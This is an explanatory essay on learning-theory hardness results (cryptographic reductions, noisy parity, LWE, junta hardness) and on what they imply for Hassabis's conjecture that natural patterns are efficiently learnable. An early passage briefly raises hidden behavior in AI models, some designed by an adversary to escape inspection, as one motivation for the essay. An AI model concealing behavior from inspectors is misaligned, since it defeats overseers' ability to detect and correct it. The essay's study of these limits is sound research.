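# What hardness results in learning theory imply for modeling human values and detecting deception

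## The claim that nature is efficiently learnable, and the terms needed to test it

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of which patterns an algorithm can learn from data, and how much data and computing time it needs. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced its standard framework in 1984. Some of the theory's results are algorithms with a guarantee of success. Others are hardness results, which are proofs that no fast algorithm can learn a certain kind of pattern, usually on the assumption that some form of cryptography is secure.

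Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has made a conjecture that seems to point the other way. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) proposed that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". A "classical" algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one.

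Hassabis cited DeepMind's own record as evidence. The game of Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, so nobody can search either space exhaustively. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its protein-structure program AlphaFold both used a large amount of computing in advance to build a model of the space, which then guided a much shorter search. Real proteins fold within milliseconds. Hassabis took this to mean that the space of shapes has a structure that directs the folding, and that a learner can pick up the same structure.

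In a July 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis explained at more length why the rest of nature should be like proteins. He called his reason "survival of the stablest". He argued that whatever lasts has come through some process of selection, so it isn't random, and a neural network can potentially learn its structure. His examples were living things shaped by evolution, mountains shaped by weathering, and planets still in orbits that proved stable. He made exceptions for man-made or abstract things such as factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn, and he thought chaotic systems could be difficult. He also said that Nobel lecturers are traditionally supposed to be a little provocative.

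His later version, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is weaker. It replaces "any pattern" with "most natural systems", adds "maybe in the limit", and describes the answers that learned models find as approximate. A single unlearnable natural pattern would refute the 2024 wording but do little to weaken the 2026 version.

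Two problems in AI safety depend on whether something like this is true. Developers want AI systems to act on what people value, and the systems have to learn those values largely from what people do and say. Inspectors want to find hidden behavior in a model, whether someone put it there or it arose in training. If the conjecture holds and covers both cases, a good enough learning algorithm will solve both problems. Hassabis's argument from selection at least applies to human values, because they have an evolutionary history. It fits less well for behavior that an adversary designed to escape inspection, which looks more like factoring.

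### What it means to learn a pattern

The conjecture leaves "efficiently" and "discovered" undefined. Valiant's framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, supplies one precise reading, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out as follows. There is an unknown target function $f$ that labels each input 0 or 1. The learner knows a function class $C$ that contains $f$. It receives $m$ examples, each an input $x$ drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$ together with its label $f(x)$, and it has to produce a rule $h$. Two numbers define success:

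- The error parameter $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable chance that $h$ mislabels a new input from $D$. It can't be zero, because some inputs may be so rare that they never turn up in the data.
- The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance that the learner ends up with a rule worse than that. It can't be zero either, because the sample might be freakishly unrepresentative.

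A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm meets both demands for every $f$ in $C$ and every distribution $D$. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The rule $h$ may take any form that a computer can evaluate quickly.

How many examples does this take? For a finite class, a learner that finds any rule in $C$ that fits all its data will succeed if

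$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |C| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a short proof of the bound. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits $m$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|C|$ bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the data is below $|C|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

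A parity function on 512 bits has a secret subset of the bit positions and outputs 1 when the number of ones in those positions is odd. There are $2^{512}$ possible subsets, so the class contains roughly $10^{154}$ functions. With error and failure probability both at 1%, the bound is $100 \times (354.9 + 4.6)$, or about 36,000 examples. That many examples are sufficient, and fewer are often enough. The sample complexity, meaning the number of examples needed regardless of computing time, depends on the logarithm of the class size, so a very large class can need only a modest dataset.

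For infinite classes, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) replaces the logarithm of the class's size. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if the number lies between $a$ and $b$, otherwise 0" can label any two points in all four ways, but they cannot give three points in a row the labels 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension of 512-bit parity is 512, because every labeling of the 512 inputs that contain a single 1 matches the parity of some subset of the bits. A class with finite VC dimension $d$ can be learned from a number of examples that grows in proportion to $d$. If the VC dimension is infinite, under some distributions no finite number of examples is enough.

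### Three barriers

A learner can fail for quite different reasons, and small changes to the parity example produce each of them.

Learning can fail because the data contain too little information. If fresh coin flips replace the parity labels, no rule predicts the next label, and more data doesn't help. In a less obvious case, the labels are correct but the last bit of every input is 0, so the examples can't show whether the secret subset includes the last position. This ambiguity is harmless in PAC learning, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. But if a later input has a 1 in the last position, two rules that differ only in whether they include that position give opposite answers, even though both fit all the examples. Aaronson considers the reliance on an unchanged distribution the basic model's most serious drawback. It also matters for modeling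 human values, because what people want may differ in ways that their observed choices never show.

**Learning can require too many examples.** If the target can be any function on 512 bits, the label of one input carries no information about the label of another, and the VC dimension is $2^{512}$. The data do contain the answer, but the learner would have to see a large share of all possible inputs to find it.

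**Learning can require too much computation.** For honest parity, 36,000 examples very probably rule out every subset that is right less than 99% of the time, but checking all $2^{512}$ subsets one by one is infeasible. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, avoids this search because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 512 unknown bits. It solves the whole system in about ten billion elementary operations, which takes seconds, but it breaks down when a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

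Computation is the main barrier for the conjecture. Servedio points out that, by the finite-class bound, a polynomial number of examples is always enough for functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute. If nature's patterns come from efficient processes, then sample complexity is a limited obstacle, and the dispute is about whether a learner can find the right rule in reasonable time.

### Easy to compute, hard to learn

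Proteins do fold, and Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this gives confidence that a classical system can model the process. The standard reason to doubt that an algorithm can quickly learn everything nature computes quickly comes from cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes takes a computer almost no time, while the best factoring methods that Aaronson describes take a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. In the formal definition in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), a fast algorithm receives $f(x)$ for a uniformly random input $x$ and succeeds if it finds any input that gives the same output. The function is one-way if every such algorithm succeeds with negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

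Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Cryptographers can then use the generator to build a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute with a secret key but which no fast algorithm without the key can distinguish from a truly random function, even by querying it on inputs of its choice.

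No fast algorithm can learn such functions. Suppose a box contains either a keyed function or a truly random one. We query the box on random inputs, give the learner the first batch of answers, and test the learner's rule on a second batch. If the function is keyed, a successful learner gets nearly all of the second batch right. If it is random, the first batch carries no information about the second, and any rule gets about half right. A fast, successful learner could therefore tell the two apart, which by assumption no fast algorithm can do. The same reasoning rules out learners that aim for much lower accuracy. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), if one-way functions exist, there are classes of polynomial-size circuits that no fast algorithm can learn even weakly (slightly better than guessing), whatever form its rule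 takes and even when the inputs are uniformly random.

A pseudorandom function with a 512-bit key belongs to a class of at most $2^{512}$ functions, so the same 36,000 examples are enough to learn it to 99% accuracy, given unlimited computation. Gaussian elimination finds a parity function in seconds, but if the assumption is right, no fast method can predict a pseudorandom function much better than random guessing.

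Computing in advance, as AlphaFold does in training, does not get around this, because the definition of pseudorandom functions in *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) already allows for it. The attacker may use "advice", a string of polynomial length for each input length, which can take any amount of time to prepare. The weights of a trained network are a string of this kind. Training in advance helps with proteins because a new protein obeys the same physics as the old ones, but a freshly chosen key has nothing useful in common with earlier keys.

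*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) starts from the belief that nature computes efficiently. Efficient processes may themselves be unlearnable if one-way functions exist, but the paper shows that some prediction is still possible by separating the process that generates the inputs from the rule that labels them. Suppose an unknown polynomial-time process produces a stream of inputs, which may depend on one another as successive days' weather does, and a fixed rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ labels them. A single algorithm can predict the labels under every such process, with its share of mistakes falling toward zero. Over $T$ rounds, its running time grows like a power of $T^d$, which is practical for $d = 2$ but not for $d = 512$. The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the data, and no efficient one is known for pseudorandom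 functions.

### What "hard" means in these theorems

P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions such an algorithm can check. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, and Hassabis told Manyika that he suspects so too. But P ≠ NP is a claim about the worst case. If it is true, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some instances of certain NP problems, but good heuristics may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. AlphaFold's success is little evidence about P versus NP, since it involves only proteins that occur in nature and an approximately correct shape counts as a solution.

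Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a cipher that can be broken for most keys is useless. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. A few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, are known to be as hard on random inputs as on the hardest ones. Aaronson notes that it is an open question whether this is true of NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP.

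PAC learning is also a worst-case standard. "Not efficiently PAC learnable" means only that each fast algorithm fails for some function in the class under some input distribution, and that combination may never occur in nature. Pseudorandom functions give a stronger hardness result, because fast learners fail even when the key is chosen at random and the inputs are ordinary.

All of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported on November 28, 2026 that P versus NP was still open and that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption algorithm. They also reported that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI labs were holding back cryptographic results, and that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. These two views are compatible.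 An attack on one cipher would undermine the results that assume that cipher is secure, but not those that assume only that some one-way function exists. A proof that P = NP would undermine all of them in principle, though, as Basu and Sabin point out, it might not yield a method fast enough to use.

"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe how quantities change as $n$ grows without limit, so they can be misleading at a particular $n$. An algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient, yet at $n = 512$ the first needs about one step and the second needs a number of steps with about 27,000 digits. Hardness can also vary with input length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that the usual statement that a class is unlearnable guarantees hardness only at infinitely many input lengths, so a fast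 learner might still work at many lengths in between.

An asymptotic theorem has no direct consequence for a single fixed function, because there is always a program that computes the function with the answer built in. The same is true of one person's preferences or one model's weights. Aaronson accepts this logical point but replies that people who reject the conclusions of the best approximate theory should explain why it fails in their case. Cryptographers deal with fixed sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attack would need at a given key length. Applying a hardness theorem to a real person or network requires first an argument that the person or network contains an instance of the hard problem, and then a similar estimate.

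## Why some simple functions resist every fast learning algorithm

A typical hardness proof shows that a fast learner could be turned into an attack on cryptography. The box argument in the previous section did this for pseudorandom functions. With error and failure probability both at most 10%, the learner's rule would match a keyed function's answer on a new input at least 81% of the time, but a truly random function's only about 50% of the time. If the keyed function is pseudorandom, no fast attacker can achieve more than a negligible gap between the two, so no such learner exists.

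The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers neural networks as well as methods nobody has invented yet. The attack takes only slightly longer than the learner, so a lower bound on the time needed to break the cryptography is roughly a lower bound on the time needed to learn.

### From encryption to formulas and automata

This argument covers only classes rich enough to express a pseudorandom function. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, gave an early answer to how simple a class can be and still be hard to learn. Servedio credits it with the first hardness results that hold whatever form the learner's rule takes. A Boolean formula combines input bits using AND, OR and NOT, and uses each intermediate result only once. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and stores only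 its current state, which is one of a fixed number.

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption, such as RSA, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. An attacker can therefore make training data without querying the function being learned. The attacker picks a random number, encrypts it, and labels the ciphertext with the number's last bit. Each pair is a correct example of the function that decrypts a ciphertext and returns the last bit. A learner that predicts this label for new ciphertexts can break the encryption.

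A simple formula can decrypt RSA if it is given the right inputs. Decryption raises the ciphertext to a secret power, which normally takes a long chain of multiplications. Kearns and Valiant shortened the chain by including the ciphertext's square, fourth power, eighth power and so on in each example, all of which anyone can compute without the key. Decryption then only has to multiply the entries that the secret key selects, and a polynomial-size formula can do that. A polynomial-size finite automaton can do it too, if each example repeats its input enough times. A fast learner for either class would therefore break RSA. Aaronson points out that inferring the rules of a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize) from random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is intractable in the same sense, because a fast method would break RSA.

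### Parity with wrong labels

Parity is easy to learn from correct labels but can become hard when some are wrong. With correct labels, Gaussian elimination finds the secret subset of 512 bit positions in seconds. Now suppose that each label is independently wrong with probability one in eight. Elimination needs 512 correct equations, and the chance that a batch of 512 has no errors is $(7/8)^{512}$, or about 2 in $10^{30}$. Drawing new batches until one has no errors would take about $5 \times 10^{29}$ attempts. If only one label in 512 were wrong, more than a third of the batches would have no errors.

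The data still contain enough information to identify the true subset. With uniformly random inputs, the true subset agrees with about seven-eighths of the labels, while any other subset agrees with about half. By a standard tail bound, 2,900 examples give at least a 99% chance that no wrong subset agrees with three-quarters of the labels or more. With unlimited computing power, we could try all $2^{512}$ subsets and keep the one that agrees with the most labels.

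The best known algorithm is due to Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman (BKW), and it takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps and about as many examples. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain how it works. The algorithm looks for small groups of equations that add up to an equation in a single unknown bit. The groups have to be small because adding equations also adds their errors. If each label is right with probability 7/8, the sum of $t$ labels is right with probability

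$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^t.$$

The probability that the sum of the equations is correct is 78% for two equations and 50.5% for sixteen. For the hundreds of equations that ordinary elimination adds together, it is practically 50%.

BKW keeps the groups small by dividing the bit positions into blocks. It sorts equations with the same last block into buckets and adds pairs within each bucket to cancel that block, then repeats this for the next block. Each round doubles the number of original equations in a sum. With 512 bits in five blocks, clearing four blocks leaves sums of 16 equations, and a majority vote among a few hundred thousand suitable sums reveals one secret bit. But each block is about 103 bits long, so there are about $2^{103}$, or $10^{31}$, buckets, and the method needs at least that many equations. Refinements that reuse equations are more efficient,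 but the basic method is impractical at this size.

A variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only $n^{1+\gamma}$ examples, for any small constant $\gamma$, but takes longer, $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ steps. It needs few examples because it generates extra equations by combining the ones it has. According to Kothari and colleagues, these two algorithms are still the best known after more than 20 years. In 1994, cryptographers built pseudorandom generators on the assumption that noisy parity is hard to learn, so hard learning problems can be used to build cryptography, and cryptography can also be used to construct hard learning problems.

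Noisy parity also falls outside the basic PAC model, which assumes that learning is realizable, meaning that some function in the class fits every label. Real data rarely meet this assumption when the class is simple. In agnostic learning, the target may lie outside the class, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best-fitting function in it.

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, replaces parity's arithmetic modulo 2 with arithmetic modulo a larger number $q$. The secret $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each example is a random list $a$ together with

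$$b = \langle a, s \rangle + e \bmod q,$$

where $\langle a, s \rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and $e$ is a small random error. In noisy parity most equations are exactly right and some are wrong, but in LWE nearly all of them are slightly wrong. The decision version of the problem asks only whether a set of examples has this form or is uniformly random.

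LWE has an advantage over most cryptographic assumptions because an algorithm that solved random LWE instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) describes how Regev gave a quantum reduction from these problems to LWE and later researchers gave a classical one. If the lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then LWE is hard on average, which P ≠ NP is not known to imply.

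The assumption that LWE is hard specifies the size of the errors. If every error is 0 or 1, an algorithm by Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge recovers the secret in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to $n^2$. Lin and Vasudevan show that when the bound on the errors grows more slowly than any power of $n$, an algorithm can solve LWE in $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ steps, even with only slightly more than $n$ examples. The learning results below use errors of about $\sqrt{n}$, which this algorithm doesn't cover.

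### Learners that use only averages

Gaussian elimination and BKW both work with individual equations. Many other learners use the data only through averages, and we can prove hardness for these without any cryptographic assumption. Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model formalizes this kind of learning. The learner specifies a quantity, such as "the fraction of examples where the third bit equals the label", and receives its value over the whole distribution, but never sees individual examples. An adversary may shift each answer by up to a tolerance $\tau$.

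No efficient SQ algorithm learns parity, even when every label is correct. When inputs are uniformly random and labels are $+1$ or $-1$, every query reduces to estimating the correlation between the labels and some function $g$ that the learner chose, with values between $-1$ and $1$. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so $g$ can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. If the query's tolerance is $\tau$, zero is an acceptable answer for all the others. With a tolerance of one in a million, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of the $10^{154}$ candidates, so the learner needs on the order of $10^{142}$ queries.

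The bound is unconditional, but it applies only to SQ algorithms, and Gaussian elimination isn't one. Noise defeats elimination, but it doesn't defeat every non-SQ algorithm. If the secret subset lies within a known set of about $\log n \log\log n$ positions, an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (BKW) finds it in polynomial time despite the noise, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do. Kothari and colleagues found a similar gap for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general family of optimization methods. To certify that no assignment satisfies many more than half of a set of random equations, sum-of-squares methods need what usually amounts to $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time, while a BKW-style algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. So a lower bound for one family of algorithms, even a broad one, is only suggestive about other algorithms.

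Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. If each step used the exact average over the distribution plus some noise, it would be a set of statistical queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that SQ lower bounds apply most cleanly to this idealized procedure. In practice, networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the average from a small batch of examples, and those examples can carry exact information. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) cites a 2021 result that SGD has the same power as SQ learning when the batches are large or the gradients have low precision.

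Outside those conditions, SGD matches the SQ model less closely. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection tenuous because the errors in SGD come from random sampling and aren't chosen to mislead. They point to earlier proofs that SGD can learn parity if it trains a specially constructed, highly artificial network. But in experiments, ordinary networks trained with SGD do badly on parity, as the SQ bound would suggest.

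Barzilai and Shamir prove limits directly for standard SGD on targets that depend on only a few directions in a $d$-dimensional input space. When the first layer of a network has almost no overlap with those directions, the average gradient is tiny compared with the randomness of individual examples, so the weights drift much as they would in a random walk. A random walk in many dimensions rarely lines up with any particular direction. Barzilai and Shamir show that standard SGD on a two-layer network can't learn periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, from a number of examples polynomial in $d$.

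These limits don't affect Hassabis's conjecture as he worded it, because it allows any classical algorithm, including elimination. They are more relevant to what today's training methods will find. A network may fail to learn a pattern that a different algorithm could extract from the same data in seconds.

### Where the border lies in 2026

Parity is unusual in that flipping any relevant bit flips the answer. Recent work has extended hardness results to classes that look much more like ordinary rules. A $k$-junta on $N$ variables is a function that depends on at most $k$ of them, and the learner doesn't know which. A decision tree checks one variable at a time and follows a branch according to its value. A DNF formula is a list of alternatives, each made up of conditions that must all hold, and its width is the largest number of conditions in any alternative.

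By the finite-class bound from the previous section, about 73 million examples are enough to learn a junta with 20 relevant variables out of a million to 99% accuracy. But the obvious algorithm checks every set of 20 variables, and there are about $4 \times 10^{101}$ of those. In general, with $k$ relevant variables out of $N$, this search takes $N^{O(k)}$ steps. Vardi (2026) proved in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that, under a strong form of the LWE assumption, no algorithm is much faster.

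The assumption concerns LWE with $n$ unknowns, modulus $q = n^2$ and errors from a bell-shaped distribution with width proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker gets $(n+1)\lceil \log_2 q \rceil + 2n$ equations, which is about 10,000 for $n = 512$. In the stronger version, no algorithm running in $2^{o(n)}$ time can tell these equations from uniformly random ones with an advantage above 1/10 at every sufficiently large $n$. The weaker version rules out only algorithms running in $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ time, for some fixed $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1.

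Under the stronger version, no polynomial-time algorithm learns $k$-juntas once $k$ grows faster than $\log\log N \cdot \log\log\log N$, which itself grows extremely slowly. For juntas on $\log N$ variables, any learner needs more than $N^{o(\log N/(\log\log N)^2)}$ steps, close to the $N^{O(\log N)}$ that brute force takes. Under the weaker version with $\beta = 2/3$, polynomial-time learning is ruled out starting at about $\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2$ variables. A $k$-junta is also a decision tree with at most $2^k$ leaves and a DNF formula of width at most $k$, so the same hardness results hold for those classes.

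The proof has the same structure as Kearns and Valiant's, with Regev's encryption scheme in place of RSA:

1. The public key is a set of LWE equations. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is 1, shifts the right-hand side by about $q/2$. The result is a list of numbers $u$ and a single number $w$.
2. The holder of the secret $s$ computes $w - \langle u, s \rangle$, which removes everything except the accumulated error and the shift. A result near 0 means that the bit was 0, and a result near $q/2$ means that it was 1.
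3. This decryption rule depends on every entry of $u$, so it isn't a junta yet. Vardi cuts $u$ into blocks and writes a table for each block, listing the block's contribution to $\langle u, s \rangle$ for every possible value of the matching part of $s$. Nobody needs the secret to write these tables, but they are long.
4. The actual secret picks out one entry in each table, and decryption only has to read those entries and $w$. Small rounding errors don't change the answer, so a few bits of each entry are enough.

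The resulting input is very long, but only a few of its bits matter, and the positions of those bits encode the secret key. A junta learner that predicted the labels would therefore distinguish LWE equations from random ones. Longer blocks give a smaller junta but bigger tables, and this trade-off produces the thresholds above.

The inputs in this proof are tables computed from ciphertexts, so they are far from typical data. Vardi leaves open whether juntas are also hard to learn from uniformly random inputs. The fastest known algorithm for uniformly random inputs takes roughly $N^{0.6k}$ steps, only a modest improvement on brute force.

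*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, July 2026) proves a hardness result from a worst-case assumption instead of a cryptographic one. The assumption is the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the standard NP-complete problem 3SAT takes $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time on $n$ variables. The result concerns monotone formulas, which use AND and OR but never NOT. Under the hypothesis, learning monotone formulas of size $n$ takes $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ time if the learner must express its rule as a monotone circuit of size at most $n^{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}$, for any fixed $\alpha > 0$. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that may use any program as its rule, so it is a much weaker obstacle than Vardi's for someone who only wants good predictions.

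On the other side of the border, two new algorithms appeared at STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. The first deals with halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and learning a single one takes polynomial time. Learning an intersection, where an input must pass two such tests, is much harder, because a negative example doesn't reveal which test it failed. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ time for this problem under every input distribution. It handles any function of $k$ halfspaces in time

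$$2^{\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(k)}}.$$

For two halfspaces, the basic idea is to pick a random direction and keep only the examples that lie far along it. The direction has a small but sufficient chance of being so close to one of the hidden tests that nearly all the remaining examples get the same result on that test. If nearly all pass, only the other test matters, and linear programming can find it. If nearly all fail, the answer is almost always "no". Either way, the learner has a rule slightly better than guessing, and a standard procedure called boosting combines many such rules into an accurate one.

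This is a theoretical advance, not yet a practical method. At $n = 512$, even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for two halfspaces would be about 1,800, making the running time worse than $2^n$. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) confirms that in November 2026 it was still open whether two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time under every distribution. Vardi reports that Stefan Tiegel had already proved hardness for slightly more than $\log\log n$ halfspaces under a lattice assumption. The unresolved range between one halfspace and that number is quite narrow.

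The second algorithm is for conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to hold at once. In the realizable case, they are among the easiest classes to learn. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some positive example violates. This method can fail if even a few labels are wrong. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2026) reduced the time for agnostic learning from $2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/2})}$ to $2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/3})}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The new time is for getting within a fixed margin of the best conjunction's error, and it is still far from polynomial.

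In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, Patel (2026) used this recent progress to show that a family of DNF formulas can be learned with polynomially many statistical queries, even though no polynomial-size list of features fixed in advance can represent every formula in the family as a thresholded weighted sum. Learners that adapt their features to the data can therefore succeed where any fixed list of that size fails. Letting a learner choose its own inputs can also help, as a later section on preferences discusses.

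AI has started to contribute to this research. Vardi states that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, helped develop the junta and decision-tree results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten AI-generated proofs, none of which concerns these classes. The most closely related proof shows that the closest vector problem on lattices is hard to approximate even within a polynomial factor. This somewhat supports the general belief that lattice problems are hard, but it doesn't show that LWE is hard. Lattice cryptography relies on approximation factors so large that complexity theorists don't expect the problems to be NP-hard at those factors.

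### How firm the assumptions are

Current hardness proofs need stronger assumptions for simpler classes of functions. For general polynomial-size circuits, the existence of any one-way function is enough. The proofs for formulas and automata assume something like the security of RSA, and the proof for Vardi's smallest juntas assumes that LWE resists every $2^{o(n)}$-time attack. It would be better to assume only P ≠ NP, but Cavalar and colleagues cite a theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that if the usual kinds of reduction could prove general circuits NP-hard to learn, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most complexity theorists think that very unlikely.

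The strongest of these assumptions is also the most at risk of being refuted. Its analogue for noisy parity is false, because BKW runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time. Lin and Vasudevan's algorithm also refutes the assumption for LWE with very small errors. It has not been refuted for Vardi's parameters, because no known algorithm runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time for errors of size $\sqrt{n}$.

AI systems now help search for such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find a rotation that maps one lattice onto another. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. For the smallest key size, exploiting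 it reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic describes it as specific to HAWK, with no effect on lattice cryptography in general. It therefore does not weaken the case for the hardness of LWE, noisy parity or RSA, for the existence of one-way functions, or for any learning result in this section. Anthropic also describes an attack on AES, the standard cipher that often serves as a pseudorandom function in practice. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a version with 7 of the full 10 rounds and needs $2^{105}$ chosen inputs, which is more data than any learner will ever have.

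The HAWK attack weakens the argument that an assumption must be sound because experts have tried for a couple of years to break it. Researchers have scrutinized LWE for more than two decades and noisy parity for longer, though little of that scrutiny came from AI systems of this strength. The damage from a future attack would depend on its speed. An algorithm that solved LWE with Vardi's parameters in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time would remove the $\log\log N \cdot \log\log\log N$ threshold for juntas, but it would be too slow to contradict the weaker assumption behind the $\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2$ threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm would remove both thresholds, but the RSA-based results for formulas and automata would still stand.

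## Whether nature produces patterns that cannot be learned

Whether Hassabis's conjecture about patterns in nature is true depends on what "nature" covers. On the literal reading, it covers everything that physically happens, including what people and their machines do, and the conjecture is false if one-way functions exist. On the physical reading, it covers only matter that nobody designed, and the conjecture is an open question. On the narrow reading, which fits Hassabis's own argument best, it covers only systems shaped by selection or long survival, and the conjecture is plausible but unproved.

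### Encrypted traffic as a natural pattern

Computers are physical objects, so the traffic between them is a pattern generated in nature. Suppose one computer keeps sending another pairs of numbers. The first number in each pair is random, and the second is the output of a pseudorandom function applied to the first with a fixed key. A short, fixed rule connects the two numbers, but by the box argument no fast learner can predict the second noticeably better than by guessing. The literal conjecture is therefore false if one-way functions exist.

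This holds even if today's ciphers, such as AES, turn out to be insecure. The 2024 conjecture covers any pattern that *can* be generated, so it's enough that someone could build a computer that runs a secure function. A learner may still pick up other features of the traffic, such as message length and timing, but that doesn't make the conjecture true, because it covers every pattern.

The same problem arises if the learner only has to generate similar data. An older result by Kearns and others shows that any collection of pseudorandom functions yields a class of distributions that no fast classical learner can learn to imitate from samples. In *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (2020), Sweke, Seifert and colleagues built a class of this kind using the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which holds that in certain groups nobody can quickly tell $g^{ab}$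 from a random element, even when given $g^a$ and $g^b$. They also found a fast quantum learner for the class, which works because a large quantum computer can compute discrete logarithms. The samples come from ordinary circuits, so quantum learners can have this advantage even when the process that produces the data is not quantum.

Hassabis excluded man-made things, so he probably didn't intend the literal reading. That reading is still worth examining because the implication also holds in reverse: if one-way functions don't exist, a great deal becomes learnable.

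### What becomes learnable without one-way functions

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested that if there are no one-way functions, a single algorithm can predict how almost any quickly generated sequence continues. They called this universal extrapolation but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied the proofs and worked out which learning problems the algorithm solves. They showed that each of the following is possible in polynomial time if and only if no function is one-way, even at just infinitely many input lengths:

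- A fast random process starts in a hidden state, then repeatedly emits an output and updates its state. From the outputs alone, the learner can imitate the distribution of the next output almost as well as if it knew the initial state.
- A fast sampling program with secret data built in emits independent samples. The learner can generate new samples from nearly the same distribution.
- A fast sampling program with secret data emits inputs together with labels. The learner can predict the labels almost as well as the best function of any kind, even one that no fast program computes.
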